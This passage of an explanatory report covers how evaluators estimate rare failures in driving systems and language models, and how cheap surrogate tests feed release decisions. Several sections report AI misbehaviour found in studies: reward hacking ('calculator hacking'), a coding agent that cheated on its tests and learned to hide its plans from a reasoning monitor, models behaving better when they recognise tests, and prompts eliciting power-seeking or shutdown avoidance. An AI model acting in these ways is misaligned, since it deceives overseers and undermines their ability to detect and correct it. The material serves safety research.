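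The researchers fixed this by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed rule, which made the dangerous move 1% of the time and otherwise followed ordinary driving. The estimated crash rate then matched the rate from 234 million ordinary tests. An evaluator testing a new system usually has no such reference, so a low estimated error is not enough evidence that the search has covered every important kind of crash.

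### Guided searches in 2025 and 2026

Most early demonstrations used simple driving programs that failed fairly often. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the software of a commercial self-driving truck. They added errors to the truck's estimate of another vehicle's position as that vehicle cut in. In 2,000 runs with random errors, the truck never crashed.

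Two learned searches did find collisions. The first used reinforcement learning to find errors that caused them. After 1,000 training runs, 94.6% of its next 300 runs ended in a collision. The second repeatedly retrained a generative model on the most dangerous errors it had produced. After similar training, it found nine collisions in 300 runs. But the first search kept finding variations of one pattern, using very unlikely errors, while the second found more varied and more plausible failures. The first is better for an evaluator who wants the most collisions, but the second is probably more informative about the risks on the road.

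Neither percentage is the truck's failure rate, because the searches selected for errors that would cause collisions and the researchers did not reweight the results. By the rule of three, the 2,000 random runs without a crash show only that the truck crashes in fewer than about 1 in 670 runs under the assumed errors.

A search that finds nothing is also weak evidence of safety. When Warner and colleagues raised one training setting of the first search, the learning rate, from 0.0003 to 0.001, the share of runs that ended in a collision fell from 96% to 3%. Anyone who tried only the higher rate would have thought the truck was much harder to crash.

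Counting failures can be misleading when many of them are nearly the same. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of generated scenarios in which only four were distinct. The other 48 differed from those four only in objects that didn't affect how the vehicle drove. It also argues that searches guided by stand-in measures of danger are not accurate enough to reproduce failures.

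Xu and colleagues addressed the problem of repeats by counting only new failures and grouping them by the agent's behaviour. Their surrogate learns from the training log how the agent and its surroundings behave, then generates several imagined runs and averages their predicted chances of failure. Uesato and colleagues' surrogate instead predicted failure directly from the starting conditions. With the same number of real simulator runs, Xu and colleagues' surrogate found 29% more new failures than the best earlier surrogate in the parking task, 22% more with a humanoid and 79% more with a simulated car, and it found a wider range of failures. These gains are smaller than the earlier factors of hundreds or thousands because the comparison is with other surrogates, not random testing.

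The simulator can be wrong too. *MultiSim*, the method in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), compares results from different simulators, since a crash that happens in only one may come from a flaw in that simulator. Adding a surrogate that predicted when simulators would give different results increased the number of valid failures found by about 38% on average and improved efficiency in two of the three driving systems tested.

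## How to estimate the rate of rare harmful outputs from a language model

In most of the tests in the previous section, rare failures came from rare inputs, such as an unlucky starting pose. A language model can also fail rarely on a single input, because it picks each token at random and may answer the same prompt differently each time. Evaluators estimating how often a model produces harmful outputs have to account for both.

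### Unusual prompts and unusual answers

Let *Q*(*c*) be the chance that the model gives a harmful answer to prompt *c*. The rate of harmful answers is the average of *Q*(*c*) over all prompts users send.

Suppose two models both give harmful answers at an overall rate of 1 in 10,000. Model A always fails on one prompt in 10,000 and never on the rest, while model B has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing on every prompt. A test that sends each prompt once will find the same failure rate for both on average. But sending any one prompt to model B 10,000 times gives a 63% chance of at least one harmful answer, while nearly every prompt is safe with model A however often it is repeated. Testers need to try more prompts to find model A's failures, but they can also find model B's by repeating a single prompt.

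Searching for rare prompts is harder than searching for rare starting poses because you can't change a prompt by an arbitrarily small amount. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, avoid this problem by searching over the model's internal activations, which are numbers, instead of over text.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark to five open models, without any jailbreak (wording designed to get past a model's refusals). Each model first answered every request once, always choosing the most likely next token. It then answered every request 10,000 times, choosing tokens at random according to its own probabilities. A small trained judge scored each answer from 0 to 1,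 and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer when asked once | Requests with at least one in 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

When asked once, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to only about five of the 313 requests, but when asked repeatedly, it gave at least one harmful answer to nearly three-quarters of them. It failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but on more after about 1,000 answers per request. This could happen if Qwen has a fairly high chance of failing on a limited set of requests and Llama has a tiny chance of failing on many. Which model is safer then depends on how many times people repeat a request.

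In the last column, a request with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer will probably count as a failure, just as one with a 1-in-2 chance will, so the column does not measure the rate of harm.

The last column is also very sensitive to false alarms. If the judge wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would seem to get a harmful answer even from a model that never gave one. The Olmo result suggests that the judge's false-alarm rate is lower. If all of Olmo's flagged answers were false alarms, and false alarms were equally likely on all requests, the rate would be about 2 in 100,000. But it may be higher on other models' answers. The 0.75 threshold also counts answers that the judge rated as only partly helpful to someone with bad intentions.

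### Sampling from an altered model

Collecting 10,000 answers to each of 313 requests takes 3.13 million answers per model. To reduce this number, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, the method from the previous section, on the model's answers instead of its inputs. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then reweight each answer:

estimated *Q*(*c*) = average of (*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)) × *h*(*x*) over the sampled answers

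Here *p*(*x*) is the chance that the original model gives the answer *x* to the prompt, *q*(*x*) is the chance the altered version gives it, and *h*(*x*) is 1 if the judge labels it harmful and 0 otherwise. Language models calculate a probability for every token they generate, so the evaluator can multiply the token probabilities to get *p*(*x*) and *q*(*x*), and therefore each weight, exactly.

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered version gives one in every five. If the altered version makes all harmful answers more likely by the same factor, 2,000, each harmful answer gets a weight of 1/2,000. A sample of 500 answers from the altered version will contain about 100 harmful ones, and the estimate will have a relative error of about 9%. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have only about a 5% chance of containing even one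 harmful answer.

The weights vary because small differences in token probabilities multiply over the length of an answer. If the altered version is 5% more likely than the original to write each token of a 100-token answer, the whole answer becomes about 130 times as likely, while being 5% less likely to write each token makes the answer about 170 times rarer. An answer of the rarer kind gets a weight of about 170 when it does appear, so a single one can outweigh the rest of the sample. A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but also makes the weights more uneven, so Angell and colleagues choose the version whose outputs they estimate will be closest to the original model's harmful answers. They do this once for each model, using a tenth of the requests.

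With 1,000 samples per request, most of their estimates were close to those from 10,000 plain samples. They report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and they could estimate chances of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts, using 20 leading but harmless questions for each behaviour. The advantage over plain sampling was larger for flattery, the rarer of the two.

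The comparison can't confirm the lowest published estimates, one of which is 5 in a trillion, and nothing else in the study shows whether they are right. The smallest nonzero rate that plain sampling can measure with 10,000 answers is 1 in 10,000, and the researchers left out requests for which it found no harm. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the plain estimate has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

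The judge is also a surrogate, and its errors further limit the estimate's accuracy. The formula estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, so taking more samples doesn't remove the judge's false alarms. When harm is this rare, false alarms can easily outnumber real failures.

### How much the wording matters

Angell and colleagues also had the language model Grok-3 write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests. The rewordings asked for the same thing and were not attempts to trick the tested model, but they could change the estimated chance of a harmful output by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording, and the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%.

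Picking the worst of 25 estimates tends to exaggerate the rate of harmful answers, because it favors estimates that are too high by chance. The researchers therefore checked their choices with new plain samples. On a subset of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer in 100 tries to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst rewordings. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

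A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to how the model handles the request in general. If users used each of the 26 wordings of the request about foreigners equally often, Llama's average rate of harm would be at least 1.1%, more than 80,000 times the estimate for the original wording. An evaluator with a fixed budget will often learn more from rough estimates for many wordings than from a precise estimate for one.

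### Three later methods

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) also sample from an altered model, but they train a new one for each event they measure. They tested 319 events on two small models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 2.6B, with outputs of 10 to 50 tokens. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token anywhere in the output. These events have little to do with harm, but they let the researchers check their estimates at very low probabilities. At every step, the model calculates the chance that the next token is the chosen one, even if it then writes something else. Adding up these chances over an ordinary output, stopping once the token appears, gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability, so the researchers could measure rates as low as one in a billion. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion outputs to measure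 such a rate to within 10%.

The tests on GPT-2 Small used 50-token outputs and events with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million. To get within a factor of ten of the true rate 95% of the time, the trained method typically needed about 1,100 samples, compared with 92 million for plain sampling. It used about 950 times less computing time, including training. For more common events, training takes more computing time than it saves. The table gives results at the same accuracy for three chosen tokens appearing in a set order within ten tokens. The last column is the computing time for plain sampling divided by the time for the trained method, so a figure below 1 means plain sampling was faster.

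| Chance of the event | Plain samples needed | Samples needed after training | Saving, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 390 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 9,700 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| 1 in 33,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 174,000 | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| 1 in 800,000 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

This is another break-even point, measured by the rarity of the event rather than the number of uses. For these events, it lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 33,000. As with the searches in the previous section, the estimate can be too low if the altered model misses some of the ways the event can happen, and Yang and colleagues warn that they can't rule this out from the weights they observe.

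In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged. Their program starts many answers at once, pauses after a few tokens, and groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. It then copies the more likely ones, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

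Suppose there are 100 partial answers with a weight of 0.01 each, and two of them look likely to end in harm. The program replaces those two with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each, and keeps 50 of the other 98, with a weight of 0.0196 each. If five of the copies end in harm and none of the other answers do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

The grouping rule is a surrogate because it predicts the result from the first part of an answer. A bad rule leaves the estimate unbiased but makes it noisier. In a toxic-story test with a 33-million-parameter model and an event rate of about 1 in 80,000, random grouping was less than a fifth as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping partial answers by their toxicity scores was also worse than plain sampling, because the first few words of a story rarely show whether it will become toxic. The best rule used the model's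 internal activations early on and the toxicity score later, and was about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

The method is less precise than its published errors suggest. The best versions had errors of 1% to 4%, but these are errors in the average of 40 runs, and the spread between single runs was larger than the rate being estimated. The reference rate came from about a million plain samples, which would have contained only about 13 toxic stories, so its standard error is about 28%.

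The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B on StrongREJECT requests, using five runs of 1,024 samples each. In the three categories they highlight, the rate of harmful answers under plain sampling was between 0.25% and 3.8%. The average estimate from their best version was off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. But the altered model gave harmful answers less often than the original in two of the three categories, so it was probably badly tuned. These rates are also high enough for plain sampling to work. The average of five plain runs of the same size would have a standard error of about 7% to 9% of the rate in the two more common categories and 28% in the rarest.

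The new method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for counting a story as toxic and reused their old samples. With the widest definition, methods that sample from an altered distribution gave estimates about 60% too low, because their samples were concentrated on the original kind of failure. The best versions of the new method were off by 1% to 2%.

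The third method deals with rare prompts. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present RareTrap, which only needs to send prompts and read the responses. It turns random numbers into prompts, using the vocabulary of a small language model, so that it can make gradual changes to the numbers. It then approaches the rare event in stages. In one test, the event was a response of at least 20,000 tokens from Claude Sonnet 4.6. RareTrap ran 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth with the longest responses, all of at least 878 tokens. It made variations of those prompts, keeping only ones that stayed above that length, until it had 1,000 again. After two more rounds, with minimum lengths of 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, 33.5% of the responses reached 20,000. Each round had kept a tenth of the prompts, so the estimate is

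0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000

This took 3,700 responses. Plain sampling would have found about one response of that length in the same number. Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models and two commercial ones. They measured overlong responses on all twelve and repetitive responses on the open models, but did not test harmful content. In the four cases they compared with plain sampling, the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval of the plain-sampling estimate.

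These figures depend heavily on how RareTrap generates its prompts. For one Nemotron model, the estimated chance of an overlong response was 54.5% when the prompts came from the model's own vocabulary and 0.9% when they came from another model's. Eshra and colleagues say the results are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating how often users would see the behaviour.

| Method | What is rare | Access needed | Training | Reported saving over plain sampling | Event probabilities tested |
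|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Answers | Model weights | None, but some tuning | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | Checked down to about 1 in 10,000 |
| Iterative Unalignment | Answers | Model weights | For each event | Over 800 times less computing for the rarest events, none for common ones | About 1 in 150 to 1 in a billion |
| Weighted Ensemble | Answers | Internal activations for the best version | None | About 2 times at 1 in 80,000 | About 1 in 26 to 1 in 80,000 |
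| RareTrap | Prompts | Prompts and responses | None | No overall figure | 100% to about 1 in 4,300 |

An outside auditor without access to a model's weights can use RareTrap, or the simpler version of Weighted Ensemble if the auditor can also have the model continue partial answers. A developer can use any of the four methods, but the largest savings come from the test that is least like a safety evaluation. Nobody can calculate the chance of a judge's verdict from token probabilities the way Yang and colleagues did for single tokens, so estimates of very rare harm are much harder to check.

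Long outputs are also a problem for methods that reweight answers. If an altered model is only 0.1% more likely than the original to write each token of a 10,000-token agent run, it is about 22,000 times as likely to write the whole run. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that do not reason at length before answering, and they suggest extending the method to reasoning models and longer conversations.

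### Forecasting from a test set to deployment

The methods described so far estimate risk for the prompts or events in the test. Developers also want to know how a model will behave on millions of untested prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts this from the largest risks in a small test set, using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the highest values in large samples.

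They first measure *Q*, the chance of the bad behaviour, for each test prompt and convert it to a score:

*ψ* = −log(−log *Q*)

A higher score means a higher risk. For many kinds of data, the share of prompts *S* that score above a high value *ψ* follows a simple rule:

log *S* = *aψ* + *b*

Jones and colleagues find *a* and *b* by fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. The riskiest of *n* prompts should be at roughly the level that only one prompt in *n* exceeds, so they set *S* to 1/*n* and read off the score:

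*ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log *Q* by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a risk of at least 1 in 10,000, and the riskiest has a risk of 1 in 1,000. In base 10, −log *Q* falls from 4 to 3, so the factor is ¾. The forecast continues as follows:

| Number of prompts | −log₁₀ *Q* | Risk of the worst prompt |
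|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | about 1 in 49 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | about 1 in 18 |

A few test results can change the forecast a lot. If the riskiest of the 1,000 prompts had a risk of 2 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from about 2% to 6%. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this sensitivity but doesn't remove it.

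Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to make forecasts, and compared the forecasts with results on much larger sets. They forecast the risk of the worst prompt, the share of prompts above a given risk, and the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers every prompt once. This chance can be high even when no single prompt is very risky. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores, whereas the method fits a line to only the highest ten.

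The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten. The last two rows come from a separate experiment, in which 100,000 system prompts could make a model choose options such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: risk of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
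| Harmful information: share of prompts above a given risk | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Harmful information: chance of at least one harmful answer (1,000 test prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: risk of the worst prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of prompts above a given risk | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Forecasts of the worst prompt's risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or more than 3,000-fold. Longer tests improved accuracy, with 86% of forecasts falling within a factor of ten when 900 prompts were used to forecast the result for 90,000. The method underestimated the worst prompt's risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, which is an advantage in safety testing because overestimating risk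 is better than underestimating it.

For harmful information, these tests usually measured the chance that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, or a key word within it, because the model can calculate this in a single step. This surrogate for the chance of any harmful answer misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers instead sampled at least 100 full answers per prompt and checked whether a key word appeared. The average error for the worst prompt was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5, but the chances were also much higher in this test, which leaves less room for errors of several orders of magnitude. Forecasts of whether the worst prompt's risk would go above 50% were right 75% of the time.

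The estimates by Angell and colleagues could replace the shortcut, and they tried a simpler forecast of their own. They split the 7,725 rewordings at random, used 30% as a test set and forecast the risks in the rest. If a share *F* of the test prompts have a risk of at most *τ*, then

chance that at least one of *n* new prompts has a risk above *τ* = 1 − *F*^*n*

For example, if 1% of test prompts have a risk above 10%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will have a risk that high. The forecasts closely followed the results on the unseen rewordings, but the paper shows this only in a graph and gives no numerical error.

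This was an easier test than forecasting the risk of new requests. Each request had 25 rewordings, so a random split almost always puts some of them in the test set and others among the "unseen" prompts. The formula also can't forecast risks above the highest in the test set. If no test prompt has a risk above *τ*, *F* is 1 and the forecast is zero for any number of prompts. Jones and colleagues' line can forecast higher risks, but only by assuming that the trend continues. They checked it for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, while popular models receive billions of prompts a day.

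### When deployment differs from the test set

Both forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as the evaluator did. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users send different kinds, and note that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) compares forecasts for ordinary use with what happened after release. The researchers took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, had a new model write it instead, and counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The study covers about 1.3 million conversations and four releases in the GPT-5 series.

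The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For some types of misbehaviour, OpenAI also had a set of deliberately difficult prompts. On those types, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, while the difficult prompts, though useful for finding failures, did so only 54% of the time.

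The simulation had less of an advantage over assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate than this assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of those.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking first seen in GPT-5.1. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues found that most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as tools that behaved differently, rather than from changes in what users asked. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. An evaluator who has realistic prompts should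 therefore also check that the model's tools and settings match those that users will have.

The same language-model grader labelled the replies before and after release, so any consistent mistake would appear in both rates and would not count as a forecasting error. The study also excluded business customers, programming interfaces and conversations with attached files, where the risks may differ. Its stated limit for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 3 in 100,000 conversations, so it would probably miss much rarer kinds.

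## What a surrogate's result can justify in a safety decision

A surrogate that misses one failure in five may be good enough for monitoring a model during training but far too weak for approving its release. The table lists four decisions in order of how serious a missed failure would be, starting with the least serious.

| Decision | Result of a missed failure | What the surrogate has to get right |
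|---|---|---|
| Tracking a model during training | A later test can still catch it | Changes between checkpoints |
| Choosing which tests to run | The budget goes to less useful tests | The order of the candidates |
| Raising an alarm | The investigation starts late or never | Enough correct flags to be worth following up |
| Clearing a model for release | The failure reaches users | High sensitivity to every serious kind of failure |

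### What each decision needs

During training, a developer mostly wants to know whether the newest checkpoint is worse than the last one. A surrogate's error matters little for this comparison if it stays steady. Suppose a judge catches 80% of harmful replies, and the true rate of such replies rises from 1% to 2%. Ignoring false alarms, the judge's figure rises from 0.8% to 1.6%. Both figures are too low, but they still show the doubling. If the model's style has also changed, so that the judge now catches only 40%, its figure stays at 0.8% and the developer sees no change. Occasional full evaluations can show whether the error is still steady.

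When a surrogate only chooses which tests to run, it has to rank the useful ones near the top. Running some randomly chosen tests as well limits the damage from a poor ranking.

An alarm can rest on weak evidence if following it up costs much less than ignoring a real danger. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous given the surrogate's result, *c* the cost of a full investigation and *L* the loss that the investigation would prevent. The investigation is worth its cost if

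*p* > *c*/*L*

For example, suppose a laboratory study costs $500,000 and would prevent a loss of $100 million if the surrogate's alarm is correct. The study is worth running whenever *p*, the probability that the alarm is correct, is above 0.5%, so an alarm would justify it even if 99% of the surrogate's alarms were false.

The same rule makes clearing a model much harder, because the evaluator can stop only when *p* is below 0.5%. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous before any testing, and the surrogate passes 90% of harmless models. If the surrogate catches 80% of dangerous ones, a pass lowers the chance of danger only to 2.4%. To get below 0.5%, the surrogate would have to catch about 96%.

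To demonstrate a sensitivity of 96% with 95% confidence, a surrogate would have to catch 74 dangerous models out of 74, and no developer has nearly that many to test it on. A developer can instead leave a safety margin by setting the surrogate's alarm lower. If models at the danger level would score 70 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, an alarm set at 70 would catch only half of them, while an alarm set at 52 would catch about 96%. The lower alarm would also send more harmless models to the expensive test. The average and standard deviation are guesses until some models have been through both tests.

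### When a cheap result can end the inquiry

The cheap tests in developers' safety frameworks are mostly hand-made tasks and question sets rather than learned surrogates, but they play the same role in the decision. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls them scalable evaluations, meaning automated tests of proxies for a dangerous capability. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability. More expensive "deep dives", such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies, then check the result.

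OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires every covered model to go through scalable evaluations before release. If the scores stay below their indicative thresholds, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may conclude from them that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action. The group can also ask for a deep dive. The framework gives no numerical margin for underestimating a model's capability. Instead, OpenAI tests a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available scaffolds, and treats the result as a lower bound on what users might later get out of it.

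OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, adds that some evaluations can help rule out a capability but can't establish it. A model that can't answer questions about a laboratory procedure probably can't teach it, but one that answers them all may still teach it badly. A low score on such a test can safely rule out the capability only if very few dangerous models would score low. OpenAI also describes its safety margin qualitatively, saying it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence.

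In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had "Critical" cyber capability. One definition of that level is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. OpenAI raised the alarm without requiring proof that Astra could do this.

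Google DeepMind bases its safety margin on time. The February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* sets the alert threshold for early-warning evaluations low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. A score below the threshold therefore settles the question only until that round, and the margin shrinks if progress speeds up.

Anthropic used to have a similar first step. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a new model needed a comprehensive assessment if automated tests suggested an advance worth at least four times as much effective computing power, or if six months of improvements in training and prompting had accumulated. Version 3 (2026) relies more on periodic risk reports in which the company argues from all the evidence. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin objects that version 3 dropped Anthropic's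 unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility, according to a summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That flexibility makes it harder for outsiders to say in advance which result would change the decision.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lets developers use lighter, automated evaluations at set points during development, but calls for more rigorous ones for the full risk assessment. It also lets them skip independent outside evaluation for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the earlier one on lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The random error on a small benchmark can easily exceed that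 margin. Under the Code, developers should also build safety margins into their risk levels to allow for evaluation errors.

### Biology questions and a laboratory trial

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Question sets are the usual cheap test for this. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) presents 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. OpenAI's o3 model got 43.8% right, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their specialities.

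In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran the kind of expensive test that a surrogate would replace. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Together, the tasks resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the participants with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

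The questions test what the model knows, while the trial tests what a novice can do with the model's help. The novice's success also depends on asking the right questions, recognising bad advice and having steady hands, so a reader who took the question scores as a measure of help to novices would have expected a much larger effect than the trial found. Virologists wrote the questions, and nobody fitted the scores to laboratory results, so there is no formula for converting 43.8% into a laboratory success rate. Fitting one would take trials with several models of different strengths.

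The trial does not show that the models were harmless either. Only four people with AI and five without it finished. A rough 95% interval for AI's effect on the completion rate runs from a fall of nine percentage points to a rise of six, so AI could have nearly doubled the rate. Participants with AI succeeded more often at growing cells, one of the individual tasks (69% against 55%), though this difference could also be due to chance.

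The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and by the time its results appeared in February 2026, developers had already released stronger models. A question set can test a new model on the day it is ready. It makes sense for evaluators to postpone a trial when a new model scores low on the questions, run one when it scores high, and avoid treating either a high score or an old trial as an estimate of how much the new model helps.

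### What happens when developers optimise the surrogate

A surrogate becomes less reliable once developers use it to train or select models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model predicts how much people will like an answer, and developers train language models to score well on it. Because human grades are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, optimised answers to score well on the smaller models, and checked the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, the smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

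One of their methods was to generate *n* answers and keep the one that the surrogate scored highest. They found that the true score followed

true score = *d*(*α* − *βd*), where *d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*)

Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers away from the model's usual ones, *α* is the initial benefit, and *β* sets how quickly the surrogate's errors reduce that benefit. The true score peaks at *d* = *α*/(2*β*). The table uses invented values of 1 for *α* and 0.25 for *β*, and assumes that the surrogate's scores follow a bell curve.

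| Answers to choose from | Surrogate's score for the winner (standard deviations above average) | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0.38 |

Someone who looked only at the middle column would choose the last row. Strong selection favours cases that the surrogate overrates, which is also why the traffic searches with a fixed surrogate failed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline but did not prevent it.

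Training against a detector can also teach a model to avoid detection. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used a language model to read a coding agent's reasoning and flag plans to cheat on its tests. After enough training with a penalty for flagged reasoning, the agent still cheated but stopped stating its plans, so the monitor raised fewer alarms because it missed more of the cheating.

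The problem extends to whole safety benchmarks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them.

Choosing a model by its surrogate score can make it look safer than it is, even if the surrogate wasn't used in training. If 50 checkpoints are equally safe and the surrogate's random error has a standard deviation of two points, the checkpoint with the best score will look about 4.5 points safer than it is. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that some dependence between a model and its test data doesn't always invalidate a result, but it can greatly increase the number of test cases needed. It is simpler to keep one surrogate for development and clear the chosen model with full evaluations that weren't used to train or choose it.

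### What METR found missing

Outside reviewers have questioned the sensitivity of safety assessments several times. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, since the model might behave better when it recognises a test. In May, METR found that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research.

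Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models is low, but acknowledges that models may have more hidden capabilities and recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples omitted from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

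The reviewers could therefore accept the conclusion without accepting that the tests were enough to support it. This matters for the next model because limited capability will stop being a reason for confidence as models improve. If the tests can't detect a higher risk, their results will look just as reassuring when that happens.

The review was a fairly light check. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to block or redact the review, though it made no redactions. The reviewers had extensive non-public data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. They again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because such a threshold is meant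 to give warning while the danger is still small.

### Broad coverage and false assurance

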